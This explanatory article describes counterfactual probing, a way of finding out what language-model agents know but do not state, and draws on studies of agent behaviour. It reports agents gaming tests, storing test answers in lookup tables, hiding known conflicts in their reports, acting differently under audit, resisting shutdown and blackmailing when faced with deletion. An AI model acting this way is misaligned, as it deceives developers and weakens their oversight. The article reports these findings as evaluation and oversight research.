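# Counterfactual probing of language-model agents: finding out what they know but do not say

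## What does it mean for an agent to know something it does not say?

Counterfactual probing is a way of finding out what an AI agent knows but does not say. An investigator changes something in the agent's instructions or situation, runs the agent again and compares the two behaviours. If the behaviour changes in a way that would be hard to explain unless the agent had a certain piece of information, the change is evidence that the agent had it. The term covers a range of loosely related methods, with no standard procedure, and all of them depend on what it means to say that software "knows" something.

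### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text, or more precisely the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a single letter. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", it computes the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Budding (2025) notes in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that chatbots produce whole essays this way. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths over an enormous number of examples to reduce the network's mistakes, so nobody writes the prediction rules by hand.

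While the network processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next. The connection strengths are fixed after training, but the activations differ from text to text, so they must contain any information the model is using about the current text. Training leads networks to form what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls internal representations. In an image network, for example, early layers may detect edges and deeper layers may combine them into faces. Here, an internal representation means a pattern in the activations that carries a piece of information and that the model's later computation uses. Finding one is difficult because the information is spread over many units and the patterns aren't labeled with their meanings.

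Many current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which argues for using this text as a safety tool, concedes that the chain of thought represents the model's reasoning incompletely. Information can shape an answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions to carry out an instruction. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes a coding agent as a model inside a "harness", a program that controls what input the model receives, which tools it can call and when the work continues. A coding agent can typically read and edit files, run tests and write a final report to the user.

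The same agent with the same instruction will often do different things on different runs. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks each word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable word, but outputs still vary in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to how busy the server is. The server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total.

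A tiny difference of that kind can change which word the model chooses, and in an agent the effects accumulate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzed 60,000 agent runs and found that repeated runs of one task often diverge within the first few percent of the text and then follow quite different strategies. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. The typical run-to-run variation within a pairing (a standard deviation of 0.0107 on their accuracy measure) was larger than the difference between the best and worst pairing averages (0.0095). This makes it harder to probe an agent by changing its instructions, because an agent that behaves differently after the change might have behaved differently anyway.

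### Polanyi and tacit knowledge

People also act on more than they can put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued 2009) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi had named this tacit knowledge in earlier writings. The book's opening example is that we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually cannot say how.

*Tacit Knowing* (1962), an earlier article by Polanyi, describes an experiment that is closer to the problem with agents. Two psychologists briefly showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The people soon began to anticipate a shock when one of these syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones preceded a shock. Someone who only interviewed them would conclude that they had not learned which syllables to fear, even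 though their reactions indicated that they had.

What people can show they know also depends on how they are asked. Polanyi mentions the spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film of him walking. A witness who cannot describe a face may still be able to assemble it from a police file of noses, eyes and chins. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) call tacit knowledge "contingent" if a new query can bring it out. They distinguish it from knowledge that is lost when someone tries to state it, as when a pianist attends to the fingers and falters. They also count five positions on whether tacit knowledge can become explicit. Some authors think metaphors and models can make much of it explicit, while others think people can show it in their actions but never state it.

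Counterfactual probing can partly sidestep that dispute, because the agent need not describe what it knows. Polanyi accepted that a motion study can identify muscular acts that make up a skill, even though the performer could not have listed them, but he added that such studies are always incomplete. A counterfactual probe resembles a motion study in that the investigator watches the agent perform under varied conditions and writes the description, instead of asking the agent for one.

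For language-model agents, tacit knowledge needs a somewhat wider definition than Polanyi's. Here it means information that shapes what an agent does but that the agent does not state, whether or not it could. The record looks the same whether the agent cannot report the information or merely does not, so the definition should not assume either.

### Three things "knows" can mean

Saying that an agent knows a statement p, such as "this file is out of date", can mean any of three things. The agent can state p when asked a suitable question, it acts as it would if p were true, or it has an internal representation of p that drives its action. These usually occur together, which is why everyday speech uses one verb for all three, but an agent can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

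A language student may recite the past tense of an irregular verb in an exam and get it wrong an hour later in conversation. The student can state the rule, but it doesn't influence how they talk. Similarly, a model can correctly repeat a requirement from its instructions and then write code that doesn't meet it.

An agent can act as though it knows something without using that information or being able to state it. Budding describes an image network that classified pictures of horses correctly by responding to a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training set. On those pictures it acted as it would have if it recognised horses by their shape, but shape did not produce its answers, and an image classifier cannot state how it identifies horses. The problem went unnoticed because the test pictures came from the same collection. Showing the network a horse without a watermark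 would have been a counterfactual probe, and would have exposed the problem.

The opposite case is a poker player who holds four aces, says nothing and bets small. The player bets small because they know they have the aces, but the bet looks like one made on a weak hand. An opponent who knows that this player likes to set traps might still read it correctly. Any judgement that someone "acts as if p" depends on an assumption about what they are trying to achieve, and for agents that assumption is often unreliable.

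The most direct evidence for the claim about internal representation comes from editing a model's internals and observing how its behaviour changes. In an experiment that Budding discusses, researchers edited a model's stored association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, replacing Paris with Berlin. The model then answered related questions as if the tower were in Berlin, describing a walk to it that passes the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had memorised the answer to each question separately, a single edit would have changed only one answer. Budding, following the philosopher Martin Davies, reserves "tacit knowledge" for internal structure that causes behaviour in this way, a stricter definition than the one adopted above.

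Evidence for one of the three claims gives some support to the others but does not establish them. An investigator who observes an agent's behaviour and draws a conclusion about what was represented inside it needs separate support for that inference.

### An invented example: the invoice function

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to write a function that totals an invoice. The specification says the function must multiply price by quantity on each line, add up the results, and refuse any invoice with a negative quantity. The developer supplies a few visible tests, none of which includes a negative quantity. The agent writes code that computes totals correctly but accepts negative quantities. The code passes every visible test, and the agent reports that the function is complete. Did the agent know that the code does not meet the specification?

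On one account, the agent did not know that the check was missing. The model had processed the text containing the requirement, but no information derived from it was still active when the agent wrote the code or the report. On another account, the model did represent the missing check, but the agent left it out because no test required it, and did not mention the omission in its report. There are also intermediate accounts, such as one in which the information was active while the agent wrote the code but not when it wrote the report. All of these would produce the same file and the same positive report.

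The developer could ask the agent whether the function refuses negative quantities, and the agent may well answer that the function does not. This answer shows that the agent can state the fact now, but it is weaker evidence about what the agent knew earlier. The question points to the flaw, so an agent that had never noticed it could find it by rereading the code. A more open question avoids some of this difficulty. In an experiment in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), agents that had altered their code to fit a faulty test admitted it in all 55 cases when the experimenter asked for a final report, although two of the models had not mentioned it unasked in any of 52 cases.

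Real agents produce code much like the invented function. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests that check features one at a time and held-out tests that combine the same features. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a table of about 2,900 lines, and wrote a program that looked them up. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Another agent's database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the agent had written the code for each type of query separately and the pieces could not work together.

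Zhao and colleagues call the lookup table a deliberate exploit and say that the database was not deliberate. The first claim is easy to accept, because it is hard to see how an agent could store the test answers one by one without any information that it was not writing a compiler. However, a separate search program selected the table as the final product. It passed over a genuine compiler from earlier in the same run because that attempt scored only 53% on the visible tests. The claim about the database is less secure because it rests on how the code looks, and an agent that had noticed the missing connections and still left them out could have written the same code.

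Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka interpret a similar finding more cautiously. In ten of their 312 runs, the delivered program broke the task's rules on data use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. They describe what the code did, which is enough for ranking agents on a benchmark, and "make no claim about intent".

### Why it matters for oversight

Someone deciding how far to rely on an agent needs to know whether it knew about a failure it did not report. Zhao and colleagues point out that coding agents now write more code than developers can review, so in practice oversight rests on automated tests and the agent's reports about its own work. If the invoice agent did not know about the missing check, the developer has an ordinary quality problem, and another test or a clearer specification is a sensible response, though it may not be sufficient. When Zhao and colleagues added visible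 tests that combine features, the gap between visible and held-out scores shrank by 26 percentage points on the database task but grew by 25 on the compiler task. If the agent did know, another test repairs this one function, but the developer has also learned that this agent can report success while leaving out a failure it knows about. That makes its reports less reliable on every task that lacks the right test.

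Conversely, a developer who mistakes carelessness for concealment will waste effort trying to catch a dishonest agent instead of writing the better specification the agent needed.

An agent might also know that it is being tested and act on that knowledge without mentioning it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, and warns that dangerous capabilities could so go undetected before release.

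## Why do agents leave knowledge unsaid?

An agent may leave knowledge unsaid because it does not recall it at the right moment, cannot put it into words, or writes it down in its reasoning but omits it from its report. As in the invoice example, all three causes can produce the same file and report, so it takes different probes to tell the causes apart.

### Facts the model has but does not recall

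Language models often fail to use facts that they state correctly when asked. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SocraticAgent*, measured this with questions that need several everyday facts at once. One question is whether Rurouni Kenshin comes from the same country as the lead character in Nobunaga's Ambition. To answer it, a model has to combine the facts that Rurouni Kenshin is a Japanese story and that players of Nobunaga's Ambition, a video game series, play as the Japanese warlord Oda Nobunaga.

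The researchers started from a list of the facts each question requires and ran two checks. In the possession check, they asked a model about each fact separately, and a second model judged the answers. Five of the seven models they tested were right 90 to 97% of the time on a single attempt, and the other two 88.5%. In the coverage check, they asked the full question, let the model reason step by step, and counted how many facts from the list its reasoning mentioned. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the two models tested this way, mentioned only 57 to 64% of the listed facts.

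The difference of about 30 percentage points probably overstates the failure of recall, because coverage counts only what the reasoning text mentions, and a model can use a fact without writing it down. When Yan and colleagues put all the required facts into the prompt, so the models had nothing to recall, coverage still reached only 68 to 74%. They take this as a sign that the reasoning process is at fault. It may also mean that the models did not need to write out every fact.

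Their second experiment is more convincing. They told each model to list the concepts a question involves and explain each one before answering. This added no outside information, yet Llama's average accuracy rose from 66% to 77% and Qwen's from 71% to 76%. Extra writing alone does not explain the gain, because having the model criticise and revise its own answer, or having several copies debate it, lowered Llama's accuracy and barely changed Qwen's. Both models reached about 84% when given the facts, which suggests that prompting for recall achieves only part of the possible improvement.

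A fact that the agent did not recall did not shape what it did, so it is not tacit knowledge in the sense used here. The agent "knew" it only in the sense that it could have stated it if asked. A direct question is therefore a poor probe, since the invoice agent could probably quote the rule about negative quantities whether or not it had recalled it while coding. A developer can learn more by running the task again with an added instruction to list all the requirements before writing any code, without naming the one in doubt. If the check appears in most of these runs and was missing from most of the earlier ones, poor recall is a good explanation. If the agent lists the requirement and still leaves out the check, the developer should look for another cause.

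### Rules the model follows but cannot state

Prompting for recall will not help when a model has learned to do something it cannot describe. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this, using a new dataset called ArticulateRules. Each item is a string of five words labelled "True" or "False" according to a simple rule, such as whether the string contains the word "lizard". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning that they trained it further on examples of this task, until it classified more than 90% of strings correctly for each of ten kinds of rule. These strings included some with misspellings, changed capitals and other alterations meant to catch a model that had learned a different rule.

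When shown labeled examples and asked to state the rule in words, the model got none right in 200 attempts. When given the correct rule and one wrong one to choose from, it beat guessing on only about half of the rules. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored zero on stating seven of the ten rules.

GPT-3 is now an old model, and its successor, GPT-4, did much better even at the time. Given examples in its prompt, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time on the three kinds of rule for which its classifications were most accurate.

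The gap has not disappeared, although the more recent tests mostly use open models that are well behind the frontier. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four such models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, 100 or 200 labeled examples, chosen so that only one rule fit them. Each example had seven or eight attributes, and the label depended on only a few of them. The models labeled 67 to 83% of new cases correctly, but the rules they stated gave the right label for only 50 to 63% of the same cases, and guessing would give 50%. For about a third of the cases that a model labeled correctly, its stated rule gave the wrong label. The models typically listed nearly every attribute as relevant.

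One objection is that the model may have had no rule to state. A model that labels 75% of cases correctly may be comparing each new case with similar examples, so its stated rule is wrong but it has no better one to offer. The forum post *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes a task designed to rule this out. The experimenters trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to convert a pair of Greek letters into a colour. One table in the prompt gave a number for each letter, and another gave a colour for each number. To get the right colour, a model had to subtract the smaller number from the larger, which the instructions never mentioned. The tables changed with every example, so the models could not memorise the answers. The models learned the task but gave false explanations of how they did it.

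The same experimenters also found that a correct explanation can mislead. In a version of the task that used addition, the models often named the right rule, but they had guessed addition about as often before any training, so their answers were not evidence that they could describe what they had learned. Failures to explain also need careful interpretation, because such narrow training can damage a model's ability to explain anything. After long training on chess puzzles, for instance, the models became worse at talking about chess in general.

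Models can describe some of what they have learned. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. In another experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision and could then report those weights accurately. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a very small adjustment to a model is enough to produce such self-description, but that it is specific to a domain. One commenter on the forum post suggests that models can more easily report a trait that people commonly have, such as a taste for risk, than an arbitrary procedure like subtracting table entries. This fits the results so far, but none of these studies tested it.

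Training can also close the gap. In another experiment in *Beyond Prediction*, a 7-billion-parameter model could state none of the rules at first. After training on both stating and applying them, it stated 97% correctly and labeled 98% of new cases correctly. When trained only on stating the rules, it stated nearly as many correctly, but its labeling accuracy fell to chance.

For knowledge of this kind, the investigator has to infer the rule from the agent's behaviour by changing one feature of the input at a time, recording which changes alter the result, and testing the inferred rule on new cases. Offering the agent a few candidate rules to choose from is quicker, but the list gives the agent information. The addition example also shows that the investigator needs to put the same question to a model without the relevant training, to see how often it guesses the answer.

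### Judgements that written criteria do not capture

Some knowledge may be impossible for anyone to put fully into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of human taste people can write down as criteria. They built 42 prediction tasks from 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven fields. The judgements included which code changes a project accepted, which papers won prizes and which jokes readers voted for.

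For each task, the researchers compared three ways of predicting the judgements. The "verifiable" predictor used only computer programs, such as one that checks whether a code change breaks any tests. The "articulable" predictor added plain-language criteria, such as whether a message explains what changed and why, which a language model applied to each text. The full predictor was a language model trained directly on the texts and the judgements. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a text people had preferred higher than one they had not, so chance is 0.5. On votes for stories in an online writing forum, the articulable predictor scored 0.665 and the full predictor 0.792. The written criteria therefore captured (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 57%, of what the full predictor had learned.

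By this measure, criteria written in words captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61 to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review, though individual tasks varied more widely. Programs alone captured 13 to 80%. In mathematics, automatic checks of correctness hardly predicted which answers people accepted on a question-and-answer site.

Spangher and colleagues tried to close the gap with more criteria, better wording and stronger judges, but most of the gap remained. On the story votes, they estimated that adding unlimited criteria would raise the score only from 0.665 to 0.668. They decline to call the remainder tacit knowledge, because they reached it by ruling out other explanations one at a time. Two people who read texts from the unexplained part could often name what the texts shared, such as a novel idea or a twist at the end.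 They found it much harder to describe those qualities precisely enough for a model to detect them.

The study concerns human judgements, and the researchers did not ask the trained model to explain itself, so the study cannot show what an agent can say about its own preferences. But it does suggest that an agent trained on human choices may have learned more than any list of criteria contains. An investigator will usually learn more about such preferences by having the agent choose between pairs of options than by asking for its standards.

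### Knowledge missing only from the report

Agents also leave out things they have already put into words. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In a temperature-conversion task, for example, one test required 100°C to equal 210°F instead of 212°F. Under the instructions, the agent had to follow the specification and could not edit the tests, but the task counted as accepted when all tests passed. No honest solution could meet all of these conditions.

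Each model worked through 120 episodes. Ozer and Nti counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the test file or wrote code that passed the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did either, and they reported the conflict in 238 of their 240 episodes. The other five models cheated in 467 episodes. Two language models then judged whether the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning and whether it disclosed the conflict in its final report, and a finding counted only if both agreed.

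| Model | Cheating episodes (of 120) | Reasoning recognised the conflict | Report explained it clearly | Report disclosed it at least in part | Recognised, but report silent or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 91 | 19 | 63 | 32 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 82 | 30 | 50 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 78 | 23 | 46 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 120 | 0 | 17 | 98 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 70 | 83 | 0 |
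| Total | 467 | 454 | 142 | 259 | 159 |

The agents recognised the conflict in 454 of the 467 episodes (97%) but explained it clearly to the user in only 142 (30%). Kimi K3 told the user something in every case, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never gave a clear explanation. Many of the partial disclosures would be easy to miss. In one episode of the temperature task, GPT-5.6 considered a special case in its reasoning and wondered "if the grader would catch it", but its report mentioned only "the repository's expected 100°C compatibility value".

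The count of recognised conflicts is, if anything, slightly low, because GPT-5.6 and Gemini provide only summaries of their reasoning. The disclosure figures are less certain because Ozer and Nti designed this analysis after reading the transcripts, one of the judges was GPT-5.6 itself, and no person checked the judges' decisions.

This knowledge was missing only from the report, so anyone who read the reasoning could have found it. Reading the reasoning is the obvious first step, but a chain of thought can omit what drove an answer, and a model trained to keep a secret may not write it down at all.

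When investigators cannot see an agent's reasoning, they can change its instructions about reporting. Ozer and Nti ran 280 further episodes, telling the agents that the specification took priority and that they should explain any conflict. No model cheated, and the agents reported the conflict in 279 episodes, so all seven models could evidently disclose the problem. However, the added instruction also warned that a test might be wrong, so the experiment does not show whether the priority rule, the request to explain or the warning mattered. In Ghosh's study, the agents admitted to altering their code whenever the experimenter asked for a final report, which suggests that a plain request is sometimes enough.

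Hypothetical questions were much worse at predicting what agents would do. GPT-5.6 rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200 workplace dilemmas that Ozer and Nti described to it, but cheated in 103 of 120 real tasks. Gemini chose the shortcut in only two of the 200 dilemmas, but cheated in every real task. To find out how an agent will act in a conflict, an investigator has to test it in a real one.

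The probe should also not look like an inspection. A note that a human auditor would review every file change cut Kimi's cheating from 57 of 60 episodes to 26 of 60, and GPT-5.6's from 97% to 75%. The note made little or no difference to the other three models that cheated.

### Rules stated but not used

An agent can also state a rule that it does not use. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) studied a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In one game, the player steps on tiles to change the shape, colour and orientation of a key until it matches a goal. At the start of the third level, the model noticed the new colour tile in all four recorded plays, and in one it called the tile a "color wheel". In three of those plays, it then walked to the goal with a key of the wrong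 colour and lost a life.

The researchers had AI readers, with access to the games' source code, examine 50 plays in which the model had got stuck. The model had stated a candidate rule in all 50. The readers judged that it tested the rule before relying on it in 11 plays, tested it partly in 25 and did not test it in 14. These proportions are unreliable, because a second reading of 32 of the plays found a test in 21 of them, while the first had found one in only 8.

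Aioanei and colleagues also trained the model to check its rules. After training, 82% of the replies that stated a rule compared it with the record of the game, up from 18%, but the model completed 55 levels on 30 new games, down from 141. The trained model wrote much longer replies under the same time limit, so the checking itself may not have caused the drop. Even so, a model that states its rules and visibly checks them may play badly.

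A model's statements carry some information about what it can do. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests whether players can work out the rules of text games, and the models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently. The rank correlation was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The strongest current models show the same gap between stating and doing. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) taught agents arbitrary rules for computer and robot tasks, such as which items to select or in what order to stack objects. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of questions about the robot rules correctly but completed only 20% of the robot tasks. Much of that shortfall may come from difficulty controlling the robot, since the model succeeded in 76% of runs on the computer tasks.

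The researchers also wrote three versions of the rule for each task, keeping the goal and the starting situation the same. Each version requires different behaviour, so an agent that acts out of habit can satisfy at most one. Success under all three is therefore much better evidence that the agent uses the rule than a correct answer to a question about it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded under all three versions on 38% of the computer tasks. Even with a 76% chance of success on each run, three independent runs would all succeed only 44% of the time.

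## How does changing the instructions reveal what an agent knows?

In the ICLWorld experiment, researchers changed the rule of a task and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed with it. The same method can test whether an agent has a particular piece of information. The investigator first predicts how the agent would act in the changed situation if it had that information, then runs the old and new versions many times.

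Finding out what an agent knows takes an experiment, because a record of its past behaviour usually fits several explanations. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) examined six typical questions about why an artificial agent behaves as it does and showed that observation alone could answer none of them. In work on human experts, Zou and Xu's *BC Protocol* (2026) also uses the term "counterfactual probing", for an especially demanding way of getting an expert to spell out unstated reasoning in an interview. An interviewer can only describe a changed case to the expert, whereas an investigator can put an agent into that case repeatedly, without the agent remembering earlier runs.

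### A worked example

The invoice example shows the steps, again with invented figures. Suppose the function must also handle discounts, taxes and rounding, and the developer supplies a few visible tests. In 24 of 30 runs the agent special-cases the tests, writing code that recognises the test invoices and returns the totals needed to pass. The developer suspects that the agent knows this code will fail on other invoices.

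A suspicion like this often comes from reading what the agent wrote. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson investigated several cases of questionable agent behaviour. They recommend reading the chain of thought to collect possible explanations, and found that careful changes to the prompt or environment were by far the most effective way to test those explanations.

Next, the developer works out what the agent would do differently if the suspicion were right, which requires an assumption about the agent's goal. Suppose the agent wants its code to pass whatever tests the developer runs. If it knows that the code will fail on other invoices, telling it that there will be more tests gives it a reason to write a general function, a reason it would not have if it believed the code was already general.

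The developer then adds one sentence to the instructions, announcing new tests drawn from the specification, and keeps the files, model and settings the same. With this sentence, the agent special-cases the visible tests in 6 of 30 runs. If x is the original instruction, x′ the changed one and B the behaviour of interest, the effect of the change is

P(B given x′) − P(B given x) = 6/30 − 24/30 = −0.60.

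The standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary by chance if the developer repeated the whole experiment, is

√(0.8 × 0.2/30 + 0.2 × 0.8/30) ≈ 0.10.

The true drop therefore probably lies between about 0.40 and 0.80. Thirty runs of each version are enough to detect a drop this large, but a drop of 0.10 could easily go undetected. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would take about 360 runs of each version.

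The developer needs this many runs because the agent's behaviour varies between them. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) recommends repeatedly sampling chains of thought (resampling) for the same reason. Anthropic's CHIVE, a pipeline that looks for prompt edits that change a model's behaviour, also starts from 30 responses per prompt.

The developer also needs to know how much the agent's behaviour changes when the original instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. After such a rewording, the agent special-cases the tests in 23 of 30 runs. This is a drop of 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.11, so general sensitivity to wording is a poor explanation for the drop of 0.60.

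Even a neutral edit can change how an agent behaves. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, gave 23 models opportunities to do things their users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. Adding irrelevant material to the scenario made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less. Small differences in wording can also give an agent different information. Gerson and Aditya, in *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, found that similar prompts, such as asking an agent to read a game's program file or to run the program's help command, can differ in how likely they are to show the agent how to exploit the game.

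### Did the new sentence supply the idea?

The drop of 0.60 is good evidence that the new sentence changed what the agent did, but weaker evidence about what the agent knew in the original 24 runs. Perhaps the agent never considered other invoices until the developer mentioned new tests, and then noticed that its code would fail on them. The neutral rewording cannot rule this out, because it does not mention new tests.

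*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during training, acted on beliefs about what their grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and another copy on documents in which it rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise. Copies of a version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if they had learned that it rewards honesty.

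For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, both well below the rate before the researchers added any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents drew attention to honesty and promises, whichever belief they taught. A researcher who had used only the documents teaching that the grader rewards finishing would have seen promise-breaking fall, and might have concluded that the model avoids what graders reward. Comparing two opposite edits largely removes the effects they share.

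The developer can do the same with the invoice task. One version of the instructions announces new tests, and the other says that the developer considered running new tests but will use only the visible ones. If the agent special-cases in 6 of 30 runs under the first version and about 24 under the second, the mention of new tests does not explain the drop, because both versions mention them. The agent must be able to work out that special-cased code would fail the new tests. It is still uncertain whether the agent had worked this out before anyone mentioned new tests.

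A probe can avoid this problem by giving the agent a choice that depends on the suspected knowledge without revealing it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) describes an experiment with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. The researchers asked it to add an automatic type check to a code library that already contained many type errors, which blocked the model from saving its work. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. The researchers let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. They reasoned that if it knew the developer would disapprove of the bypass, it should choose a narrow review more often after bypassing the check than after fixing the errors. It never did. The choice was the same in both cases, so its wording would not have explained a difference. But finding no difference does not prove that the model didn't know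 the developer would disapprove, because it may have had no wish to hide what it had done, or may have recognised the test.

An edit can also act mainly as an instruction. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents coding tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, as Ozer and Nti did. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under one prompt and 1% under the strictest, which told it to examine the tests critically, and to stop and explain if it found any that were flawed. GPT-5 could evidently recognise the contradiction when told to look for one, but this does not show that it had done so in the runs where it cheated.

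Sometimes an agent's own writing shows what it knows, and no probe is necessary. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and collected 681 runs in which two AI judges agreed that the agent had exploited one. In 404 of those runs (59%), the agent identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. Probes are most useful for runs like the other 277, in which the agent did neither.

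### What different edits can show

The sentence about new tests changes a fact about the agent's situation. An investigator can also change the agent's goal, its role or the stakes, and these edits provide different evidence.

Changing a fact is the most direct way to test for a particular piece of information. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company. The company's documents included a legal review saying that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model raised concerns in the email to investors in 65% of runs. It never raised concerns when they replaced the surveillance material with something mundane. This shows that information from the review shaped the emails, including in runs where the model did not explain itself.

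Removing only the ethically troubling material reduced the rate from 65% to 35%. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several possible motives together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference on its own, but noticeably reduced the rate once several other motives were gone. An agent may therefore be using a fact even if changing that fact alone has no effect, because other reasons can be enough to produce the same behaviour.

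The agent may also not believe what the investigator tells it. Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their models partly because a model may reject an implausible claim in its prompt, or treat the claim as a sign that someone is testing it. Gerson and Aditya found that letting an agent experience something can work better than describing it. They had agents play tic-tac-toe on a large board against a strong opponent and gave them an opportunity to cheat. OpenAI's o3 cheated more after losing a practice game than after winning one. When the researchers only told o3 that it had won or lost a practice game, the difference mostly disappeared. In the invoice task, the developer could let the agent submit its code once and see it fail new tests, though this would also teach the agent that the code is faulty.

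Changing the goal tests the assumption that other probes rely on. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined reports that models sabotage attempts to shut them down. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems until it learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown, which would prevent it from submitting its answers. The researchers had told it in advance to allow the shutdown, but it did so immediately in only 84% of 1,000 runs. When they made clear that this instruction took priority over the maths, it complied in all 1,000. It also always complied when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers.

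The researchers concluded that conflicting instructions explained the model's resistance to shutdown better than a drive to survive did. A commenter replied that the model may well have understood that shutting down would stop it from reaching its goal, but given more weight to a clear instruction. On this reading, the goal edit changed what the model did, but the model may have had the same information about the shutdown throughout. Similarly, if the invoice agent stops special-casing when the developer tells it to put the specification first, it may have known all along that its code was inadequate.

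Changing the stakes shows whether an agent takes account of a cost or benefit, and an investigator can vary the amount. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, a win was worth 10 points and a loss was worth −1. The agent could buy hints as a legitimate alternative to cheating. As hints became more expensive, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro bought fewer and cheated more. At 11 points per hint, a player who bought one and won would finish with −1, no better than losing. These three models almost never bought a hint at that price, but three weaker models often did. Because the instructions differed only in the price, the change is unlikely to have given the models a new idea, and those that responded to the price must have been taking it into account.

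Changing an agent's role usually reveals the least about what it knows. In one test, Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail when faced with deletion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Hopman and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 86% to 18% by removing an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals. The facts about the deletion did not change, so the two versions mainly differed in what the model took its task to be and what it paid attention to. A change of role can still show what an agent can notice. If the invoice agent finds the flaw when reviewing the same code, it can recognise such flaws, but it may not have noticed this one when it wrote the code.

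Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of 11 scenarios independently and collected 628,653 runs. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and the humans' goals, telling it not to misbehave, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. Facts about consequences, such as whether misbehaviour would succeed, had small effects. The models may have paid little attention to consequences, but the difference may also come from how the scenarios were written, since the researchers described the conflicts over several paragraphs and the chances of success more subtly. They also do not know whether the models believed what the scenarios implied.

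### Running the case and asking about it

Asking the agent, "Would you write different code if I planned to run new tests?" may not be a reliable substitute for these runs. Ozer and Nti's workplace dilemmas showed that an agent's answer to such a hypothetical question can be a poor guide to what it does.

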